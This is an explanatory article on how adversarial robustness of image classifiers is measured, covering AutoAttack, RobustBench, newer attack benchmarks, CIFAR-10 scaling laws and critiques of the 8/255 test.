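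Suppose a network gives four classes logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the class with 5 is the true one. A second network always predicts the same classes as the first, but its logits are 100 times as large.

| | Logits 5, 3, 1, 0 | Logits 500, 300, 100, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a wrong answer, according to the network | 0.14 | about $10^{-87}$ |
| Cross-entropy gradient for the true class's logit (magnitude) | 0.14 | about $10^{-87}$, stored as 0 |
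| Ratio loss | −0.5 | −0.5 |

PGD stalls on the second network because the gradient is zero. The ratio loss has the same gradient on both networks, because the second network's logits change 100 times as fast with each pixel but the denominator is also 100 times as large.

One published CIFAR-10 network had this problem. It classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, but APGD with a targeted version of the ratio loss reduced it to 41.16%. Dividing the network's logits by a constant also made ordinary PGD much more effective.

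The margin loss does not stall on large logits either, but it was less reliable than the ratio loss in Croce and Hein's tests. On some networks, attacks using the margin loss left the classifier's accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than attacks using the ratio loss, and they never left it more than 5 points lower.

For a target class $t$, the loss becomes

$$-\,\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}.$$

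The denominator has to change because the original one can equal the numerator. If the true class ranks first and the target third, the original fraction is always 1, so the attack has no gradient to follow.

AutoAttack uses this loss to target the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, much as MultiTargeted does. The targeted attack was stronger than an untargeted one with five restarts in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On MNIST, the untargeted attack did better on six of nine networks, which fits Gowal and colleagues' finding that targeting helps less on that dataset.

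### The boundary attack and the square attack

AutoAttack also includes FAB, which Croce and Hein (2019) introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. This white-box attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. At each step, it treats the network as linear to estimate where the class boundary lies, then moves to that estimated boundary, biasing the step towards the original image. When it finds an adversarial example, it moves part of the way back to the original and continues from there. The attack succeeds if the smallest perturbation it finds is within epsilon.

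The untargeted version of FAB needs a gradient for every class, which is too slow on ImageNet. AutoAttack therefore includes a version that uses the boundary with one target class at a time, again for nine classes.

Square Attack uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) designed it in *Square Attack* as a random search that uses only the network's scores. It changes the perturbation in a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if the loss improves. The perturbation stays close to the largest size allowed, and the squares shrink as the search goes on. AutoAttack gives it 5,000 tries per image, while each run of the white-box attacks takes 100 steps.

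### One score from four attacks

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The table shows how each attack did alone on the 49 non-random results. The last column is for a CIFAR-10 network with the k-winners-take-all defence and a clean accuracy of 79.28%.

| Attack | Scores below the designers' figure | Largest shortfall against the best single attack | Accuracy left on the k-winners network |
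|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points | 39.99% |
| APGD, targeted ratio loss | 45 of 49 | 12 points | 32.34% |
| FAB, targeted | 39 of 49 | 59 points | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 points | 20.44% |
| All four | 48 of 49 | – | 18.50% |

FAB failed on every image that the k-winners network classified correctly, but Square Attack succeeded on most of them. The gradient attacks then fooled the network on some images that Square Attack had missed, lowering the combined score by another two points.

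### The re-test of published defences

Croce and Hein tested networks from 35 papers, mostly from leading conferences. Of the 49 scores reported for non-random defences, all but one were lower under AutoAttack, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points and eight of those by more than 30. The exception had a reported score of 52.81% and scored 52.84% under AutoAttack. The designers of that defence had used an attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps, which needs far more computation than AutoAttack. Some designers had tested only part of the test set, so sampling error may explain some of the smallest differences.

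For randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step of APGD, left out FAB, and averaged accuracy over five runs. All nine accuracy scores fell, seven of them by more than 10 percentage points. The largest fall was from 47.6% to 9.9%.

All nine MNIST scores also fell, at an L-infinity epsilon of 0.3:

| MNIST defence | Designers' figure | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on interval and CROWN bounds | 96.4% | 94.0% |
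| Interval training | 93.9% | 92.8% |
| TRADES | 95.6% | 92.8% |
| Training to increase each image's margin | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Control of the network's level sets | 97.4% | 90.9% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 89.6% | 88.5% |
| Training against a learned attacker | 94.6% | 88.0% |
| Fast one-step adversarial training | 88.8% | 82.9% |
| Manifold mapping | 64.3% | 0.0% |

Square Attack was the strongest single attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, it lowered accuracy to 88.56%, while neither version of APGD got below 90.57%. The network's threshold filters probably explain much of this gap.

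The network at the top of the table also provides a check on AutoAttack. A verifier had proved that the network's robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. The vulnerable images that AutoAttack missed therefore make up at most 0.64% of the test set.

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

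### Which defences RobustBench admits

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench* (2021), built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack. It covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with L-infinity limits of 8/255 on the two CIFAR sets and 4/255 on ImageNet. They exclude three types of defence on which standard attacks often fail even though the defence adds little robustness:

- **Zero gradients.** A network that rounds its input, for example, blocks gradient attacks. BPDA can get around this, but someone has to adapt it to each defence.
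- **Randomness.** The answer to the same image can vary between runs, so robust accuracy no longer has a single meaning. Noise also weakens both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks.
- **An optimisation loop during classification.** Computing a gradient through the loop is very difficult or very expensive.

These rules exclude many of the defences that adaptive attacks broke, but they would also exclude DiffPure and ABS, which kept some robustness under attack. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard. They chose reliable scores over admitting more kinds of defence, and said they would relax the rules if a reliable standard test for the excluded defences appeared.

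Designers must also publish a paper and share the trained network, so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. AutoAttack runs its four attacks one after another, trying each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. This gives the same kind of combined score as running all four on every image, but takes less time.

AutoAttack issues a warning of possible gradient masking when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points further than the gradient attacks did. The k-winners network prompted this rule. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack on the network with 30 restarts instead of one, its accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. In 2021, the network was the only leaderboard entry with a warning.

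### Defences that suit the test

A defence can pass a fixed test without being robust, as Tramèr and colleagues had objected. Designers may build such a defence deliberately, or arrive at one by keeping whatever scores best. Croce and colleagues reply that the leaderboard doesn't depend on AutoAttack alone. Anyone can submit a stronger attack on an entry, and a separate column lists the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached. RobustBench describes AutoAttack and the submitted attacks as complementary, and treats this "best known" accuracy as the figure of interest.

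MeanSparse shows why the second column matters, because its apparent gains under AutoAttack came from a weakness in the test. The method modifies an adversarially trained network by adding an operation that removes small variations in its internal features. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists 73.71% for the original network and 75.28% for the modified one under AutoAttack, but an attack that combined APGD with BPDA lowered the modified network's score to 73.10%, below the original's. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a rise from 42.67% to 44.78% under AutoAttack, but the best known figure for the modified network is 42.25%, again below the original's.

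The column can correct a score only if someone has designed a better attack for that entry. When the two figures are equal, the defence may be that robust, or nobody may have tried hard enough to break it.

### A faster attack with relaxed limits

AutoAttack is also slow, especially on robust networks, because every image that survives has to go through all four attacks. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that testing two leading CIFAR-10 networks takes 114.6 and 177.0 hours on a single V100 GPU.

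Their faster attack lets the perturbation temporarily exceed epsilon. It aims at a few of the most probable wrong classes in turn, for up to 150 steps each, divided into blocks of 30. At an epsilon of 8/255, the first block works as follows:

1. For ten steps, each of size 4/255, the limit is 12/255.
2. For the rest of the block, the limit is 8/255, except for one step at 4/255 that pulls the search back towards the original image.
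3. After every step, the attack clips a copy of the image to 8/255 and checks whether the classifier gets it wrong. It stops at the first success.

The next block halves the step size to 2/255 and relaxes the limit only to 10/255. All the adversarial examples are within the original limit, so the attack fits the threat model.

Pan and colleagues tested their attack on 105 RobustBench networks. It reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did on 95 of them and used on average 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes. The differences in accuracy were small. On a leading CIFAR-10 network, for example, accuracy was 73.59% under their attack and 73.71% under AutoAttack.

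To check whether luck explained the difference, they took 18 images on which only their attack had succeeded and ran AutoAttack on each with 100 random seeds. It failed every time on ten images. On each of the other eight, it succeeded in 5% to 47% of runs, so a single run can miss adversarial examples that another run would find.

Much of the attack's speed probably comes from concentrating on a few target classes, stopping early, and omitting Square Attack. The relaxed limit may not be the main source. Without it, six networks kept 0.12 to 0.27 points more accuracy under the attack, which made the attack about as strong as AutoAttack. However, a tester who omits Square Attack and uses only gradients loses AutoAttack's main way of detecting gradient masking.

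### What each of the four attacks adds

Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured how much each part of AutoAttack contributes in *Less is More?* (2025). They attacked four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255, adding one attack at a time. The fourth network uses the k-winners defence. The table gives success rates for attacks run without random starts or averaged gradients, and the number of passes per image on the first network.

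| Attacks included | Passes per image | WideResNet | PreActResNet | Transformer | k-winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 196 | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 64.3% |
| Plus targeted APGD | 1,440 | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.8% | 75.6% |
| Plus FAB | 3,290 | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 75.6% |
| Plus Square Attack | 6,683 | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 86.5% |

FAB and Square Attack found almost nothing new on the three ordinary robust networks, although they used more than three quarters of the computation on the first. Square Attack added about 11 percentage points on the k-winners network. Random starts and averaged gradients made little difference on the ordinary networks.

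Melis and colleagues recommend using only the two APGD attacks on standard robust networks and the full set when a tester suspects masking. But testers often don't suspect masking until Square Attack reveals it. A compromise would be to run Square Attack on a small sample of the surviving images. This would take little compute, and a gap as large as the one on the k-winners network would show up quickly.

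They tested only CIFAR-10 and acknowledge that other datasets may differ. MNIST clearly does, because Square Attack lowered the scores most there. The case for keeping FAB is weaker, since it successfully attacked at most one additional image in 1,000 on any of the four networks in this setting.

### AttackBench, a test of the attacks themselves

Like new defences, new attacks are hard to compare because their designers choose the networks, settings and amount of computation used to test them. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks, allowing each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

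They plotted accuracy against perturbation size for each attack. They then drew a best curve from the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks had found for each image. An attack's optimality is

$$\frac{a\,\epsilon_0-A}{a\,\epsilon_0-A^*},$$

where $a$ is the network's clean accuracy, $\epsilon_0$ is the size at which the best curve reaches zero, $A$ is the area under the attack's curve up to that size, and $A^*$ is the area under the best curve. For example, if clean accuracy is 0.9, the best curve reaches zero at 10 grey levels, and the areas are 3.6 and 3, the attack's optimality is $(9-3.6)/(9-3)=90\%$.

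Targeted APGD had the highest average optimality on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, at 97.6%, followed by ordinary APGD at 97.5%. This supports Melis and colleagues' conclusion that APGD accounts for most of AutoAttack's effectiveness. The leading L2 attacks reached only 92.9%. No attack reached 100% in any norm, so combining several attacks still helps.

The implementation mattered as much as the attack. For L1 attacks on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code had an optimality of 90.9%, but the version in a widely used library had about 26%. That library defaulted to five random starts instead of one, which used up the allowed passes before the attack could try smaller perturbations. For L-infinity attacks on ImageNet, another library's APGD had an optimality of 97.0%, compared with 39.1% for the original code. Cinà and colleagues noted that the original used cross-entropy by default, while the library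 used the ratio loss. A paper that reports accuracy "under APGD" without naming the implementation and its settings therefore omits details that can greatly change the result.

Optimality measures an attack only against the others in the pool, so an attack that scores near 100% may still miss smaller perturbations. Cinà and colleagues also ran nearly all the attacks at their default settings, and a low-ranking attack might do much better if tuned.

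### Ensembles that cover every epsilon

AutoAttack measures accuracy at only one epsilon, so Scionis and colleagues built sets of minimum-norm attacks to draw their curves of accuracy against epsilon. For each image, these attacks search for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel it.

The researchers chose the attacks with an automatic procedure. It starts from an empty set and repeatedly gives more passes to whichever attack would raise average optimality most per extra pass, stopping when the budget runs out or nothing improves the result. They ran it on 17 networks with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, then tested the resulting sets on 13 other networks. Each larger set extends the smaller one, so a tester can begin with 4,000 passes and continue only if the comparison is close.

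The table shows how many of the 13 unseen networks the 12,000-pass sets attacked at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Over the whole curve | At RobustBench's usual epsilon or AutoAttack's L1 limit | Average change in accuracy at that epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

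The new sets clearly improve on AutoAttack in L2, where even the 4,000-pass version matched or beat it at the usual epsilon on all 13 networks. In L-infinity, the norm that most defences target, AutoAttack was still slightly stronger at its usual epsilon and used fewer than 6,700 passes per image on every unseen network, so a tester who needs only that score has little reason to switch. But testers have to rerun AutoAttack for each new epsilon, and Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values per network to approximate its curve.

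They suggest rejecting a new defence after 4,000 passes if its curve is already below an established defence's 12,000-pass curve, because more passes can only lower the new curve. This is a sensible way to save time, but it doesn't prove that the new defence is weaker, because the established defence's curve is also an upper bound and a better attack might lower it further.

The sets contain only white-box gradient attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the sets cannot fairly test defences with masked gradients. Gradient-free attacks could be added to the pool, since the method needs only the distance each attack finds. Until then, anyone using these sets also needs Square Attack or a similar search to check for masking.

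## How far robustness on CIFAR-10 has risen, and what limits it

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 classifies 44.04% of test images correctly under AutoAttack at an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255. In April 2026, the top network on the RobustBench leaderboard scored 73.71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues presented that network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), where they also predict that scores on this test will level off near 90%.

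### What raised the score

The table shows the main steps and the lowest accuracy RobustBench lists for each network. A WideResNet-70-16 has 70 layers, each 16 times as wide as in the basic design.

| Year | Network | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
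| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first gain came from training the same architecture with the TRADES method. Most later gains came from larger networks and more images. One 2021 method, which used 100 million synthetic images, scored 58.50% on the leaderboard with its smallest network, 63.38% with a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% with a WideResNet-70-16.

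Synthetic images are made by a generative model in the style of CIFAR-10. The WideResNet-70-16 scored 57.14% without additional images, 64.20% with a million synthetic ones and 66.10% with 100 million. With only 50 million images from a newer generator, it scored 70.69%. The training methods also differed in other ways, but the last result suggests that image quality matters as well as quantity.

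Mądry and colleagues had already seen that robustness on CIFAR-10's training images hardly carried over to new ones. Extra images help with this weakness.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. An ordinary training step takes about as much as running the network forward three times. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a step with a ten-step attack and the TRADES loss takes the equivalent of 27 forward runs, or nine times as much as an ordinary step.

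### How the scaling laws were fitted

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. To fit one, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. FID measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and is 0 for a perfect match.

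Their main formula for the loss, with $N$ parameters and $D$ training images, is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third is a minimum that only better images can lower.

They fitted the formula in two stages. Forty runs on the best images gave all the constants except the two exponents on FID, which came from three other sets of images. The formula predicted the loss well on two held-out sets, but it fitted the worst images poorly.

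The linear fit $1.2575-0.7496\,L$ then converts the loss $L$ into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about one percentage point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. The formula gives the following predictions.

| Case | Network term | Image term | Floor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 366 million parameters, 500 million images, FID 1.65 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.561 | 73.6% |
| Unlimited parameters and images, FID 1.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.561 | 83.7% |
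| Unlimited parameters and images, FID 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.480 | 89.8% |

The first row roughly describes the record network, which was trained on 500 million images, with one real image for every seven synthetic. The synthetic images came from a set of 300 million distinct ones, so some were repeated. After allowing for the difference between the two attacks, the prediction is about one percentage point too low.

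The formula also showed that the previous record network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its amount of training data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same compute, scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the previous record.

### How far the plateau can be trusted

The predicted plateau near 90% requires perfect synthetic images, which no generator makes. With the best generator in the study, the same formula gives a plateau of about 84%.

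Progress towards either limit would be slow. Halving the network and image terms for the record network would require about 18 times as many parameters and 20 times as many images. Training would then take more than 350 times the compute, for a gain of about five points. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations even with unlimited real CIFAR-10 images, compared with just over $10^{21}$ for the record network. The $10^{30}$ operations would take 25,000 current GPUs about 3,000 years.

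The short-range predictions have passed real tests, but the plateau is extrapolated far beyond any training run, and its level depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a second formula with a floor, which puts the limit for perfect images at about 87%. A third method fits a simple power law to the best loss at each level of compute and has no floor. For one of the better generators and $10^{25}$ operations, it predicts a loss of 0.50, which is below the main formula's limit of 0.56 for those images. Converted to accuracy, the three predictions at that level of compute are about 88%, 80% and 79%.

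All the fits also assume one family of networks and one training method. They are therefore good evidence that scaling up the 2024 recipe will take a great deal of compute, but weak evidence about what a different method could reach.

### What three people saw in the attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether the floor reflected a fault in their formula or in the test. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 test images that the record network got wrong under AutoAttack. The raters worked in batches of 100 over several days and marked each answer as high or low confidence. They labelled the attacked images first and the unaltered versions afterwards. GPT-4, a language model that can read images, served as a fourth rater.

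On average, the people were right on about 64% of the attacked images. Assuming they would also have been right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4.

People scored below 100% partly because some attacked images no longer showed their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong label. The rest showed no clear object.

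Such images become more likely as defences improve, because fooling a robust network requires an image that looks more like the wrong object. Faint patterns that mean nothing to a person can fool an undefended network.

The study shows that label changes, which Tramèr and colleagues had demonstrated on MNIST at much larger epsilons, also happen on CIFAR-10 at the standard 8/255. Its estimate of how often they happen is rough, for several reasons:

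- Three colleagues who know the purpose of a study are not a representative sample of people.
- They saw the attacked version of each picture before the clean one, so familiarity may have helped them on the clean images.
- Nobody checked the assumption that people would get the other 7,371 images right.
- Some of the errors had nothing to do with the attack. On the clean versions, the raters did about 25 points better, which would put them at about 97% overall, not 100%. The attack therefore accounts for roughly 6.6 of the 9.5 points that they lost.

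Dropping the 727 invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. But only images the network had misclassified could be dropped, so this correction can only raise the network's score. An attack on another network would produce different invalid images, which makes it hard to agree on one list for all networks.

The agreement between the human score and the predicted plateau may be a coincidence. The benchmark scores every answer against the original label, so a classifier could score above 90% by giving that label to perturbed images that people now classify differently. The certified MNIST network did this. Human accuracy therefore does not limit the benchmark score, but a network that scored much higher would probably be making the same mistake as the MNIST network.

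### Why a leaderboard figure is provisional

Two methods appear to beat 73.71%, but neither does so under an attack adapted to it. One is MeanSparse, whose score on the record network fell from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% under an attack that used BPDA.

The same thing happened on another network. RobustBench lists the original at 71.07% robust accuracy and the MeanSparse version at 72.08% under AutoAttack, a gain of about one point. Under the adapted attack, it lists the MeanSparse version at 68.94%, about two points below the original.

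The correction was larger for an entry that adds a differential-equation layer to an existing robust network. Its accuracy dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers computed the perturbations on the original network and applied them to the modified one.

Even the record of 73.71%, which RobustBench still listed in April 2026, may be slightly too high. A network with the same AutoAttack score had 73.59% accuracy under the faster attack by Pan and colleagues.

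### Noise and filters in front of the network

The other method, from *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026), is a preprocessor. It adds random noise to each pixel, with a standard deviation almost six times epsilon, then smooths the image many times with a bilateral filter. This filter averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour, so it removes noise but keeps edges sharp. The classifier is adversarially trained with the preprocessor in place.

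The argument for combining noise with filtering is that each helps with a different arrangement of adversarial examples around an image. Noise helps when they lie in thin strands, because a random push usually moves the image off the strand. Filtering helps when they lie near the edge of the allowed region, because it pulls the attacked image back towards the original. On a small network without adversarial training, accuracy under a ten-step attack was 1.0% with filtering alone, 25.5% with noise alone and 36.5% with both.

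With adversarial training, Stalder and colleagues report these results:

| Network | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | AutoAttack averaged over the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, plain | 20 million | 90.12% | 64.40% | – |
| The same with the preprocessor | 20 million | 90.52% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WideResNet-82-12 with the preprocessor | 50 million | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

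The 74.32% is 0.6 points above the record, and the network is half the size of the record-setting one and took about 35% of the compute to train. But the defence is random, so the last column is the fairer test, and there the result is 0.7 points below the record. The table also overstates the gain on the smaller network. RobustBench lists 67.31% for a plain network of that design trained with 20 million synthetic images, about three points above the table's baseline. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully reproduce published scores and do not know why.

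Their tests do not rule out a stronger attack. The attack they designed for this defence leaves out the noise and targets the network through the filters alone. They argue that the noise averages to zero, so the filtered clean image is the preprocessor's average output. That would be true of a linear filter, but a bilateral filter is not linear. The attack therefore targets a somewhat different classifier from the one under test, a shortcut that had failed badly against PixelDefend. It also ran for only ten steps.

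There are signs of gradient masking too. On the small network, the best version of the preprocessor kept 47.3% accuracy under a ten-step attack that ignored the randomness, but 30.8% under a 50-step attack that averaged just two gradients at a time. Stalder and colleagues think that masking explains some of the gains at larger perturbations. They argue that the rest is real because the preprocessor still helped under their custom attack. That may well be right, but nobody outside the group has tested it.

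Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their case studies that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason for it. *NADD* (2026) reports that its purification defence beats adversarial training under AutoAttack but trails it under PGD. PGD is normally the weaker attack, so the reversal suggests that AutoAttack misses adversarial examples on the purifier, which is another reason to distrust AutoAttack on random defences.

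### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without saying what an undefended network would achieve. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 networks from RobustBench. On CIFAR-10, the best undefended classifier in the comparison has a clean accuracy of 99.50%, while the 98 networks defended at 8/255 average 87.49%, a gap of 12 points. For the ten most robust, the gap is 5.85 points.

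Part of the gap comes from architecture, because the best undefended classifiers use newer designs. The average gap was 7.6 points when each defended network was compared with an undefended one of the same or a similar design. Bunzel had no exact match for more than half of the CIFAR-10 networks and used a related design instead. The average was 7.9 points where an exact match existed, so the substitutions do not seem to have distorted the result much.

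The record network is 93.68% accurate on clean images, 5.8 points below the best undefended classifier. If the undefended classifier gets every attacked image wrong, the record network makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 7% of images are attacked within the 8/255 limit.

The loss of accuracy on clean images has shrunk since the 2017 network, which was only 87.14% accurate on them. A designer can shrink it further by giving up some robustness. One leaderboard entry combines a robust network with an ordinary one and reaches 95.23% accuracy on clean images and 68.06% under attack. The loss is larger on harder datasets. The average gap to the best undefended classifier was 17.9 points on ImageNet and 29.5 on CIFAR-100.

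*VanillaBench* also shows how a provisional score can spread. It takes robustness only from the AutoAttack column, so in July 2026 it still named the MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%.

### Is 8/255 on small images the right test?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that the benchmark is a poor guide to practice, mainly because AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are so strong that a simple detector can catch them. The detector measures the strength of each spatial frequency in an image and passes these values to a standard classifier, which labels the image as altered or unaltered.

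On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 every time, but the detector caught every image the attack produced. It missed 43% of the successful adversarial examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack and 53% of those from DeepFool, which is no better than guessing. An attacker facing this detector would therefore do better with one of these older attacks.

Lorenz and colleagues also doubt that results on CIFAR-10 carry over to the larger images that real systems use, because AutoAttack's images became easier to detect as image size increased. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 pixels a side, the detector missed 11% of them, compared with 4% at 64 pixels. The older attacks stayed about as hard to detect. Lorenz and colleagues worry that the benchmark may hold back defences that would be useful in practice. The 2024 revision of *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for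 Adversarial Robustness?* adds that people can also spot the changes to the images.

The experiment's two weaknesses are that the network had no adversarial training and that the attacks used perturbations of different sizes. The Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool search for the smallest change that works, which was tiny on this network, while AutoAttack uses whatever epsilon allows. On a robust network, the older attacks would also need much larger changes, which might be just as easy to detect. Lorenz and colleagues found that AutoAttack was still easier to detect at smaller epsilons, but they tested this on the same kind of undefended network.

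The other weakness is that none of the attacks tried to evade the detector. Adaptive attacks had already reduced other detectors to catching nothing.

Croce and colleagues, who designed RobustBench, describe robustness to small norm-bounded changes as "necessary but not sufficient", a more modest claim than the one critics attack. They started with L-infinity and L2 limits because researchers had studied these most. On this view, a classifier that fails at 8/255 has a real fault even if a separate detector would have caught the image. A user who can add a detector still needs to know how robust the whole system is, which a score for the classifier alone does not measure.

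Croce and colleagues also say that the usual limits are too small to change an image's true label. In the three-person study, however, up to 7% of CIFAR-10 test images can lose their original class within the 8/255 limit. This directly contradicts the assumption, so the study is better evidence against 8/255 than the detection results are.
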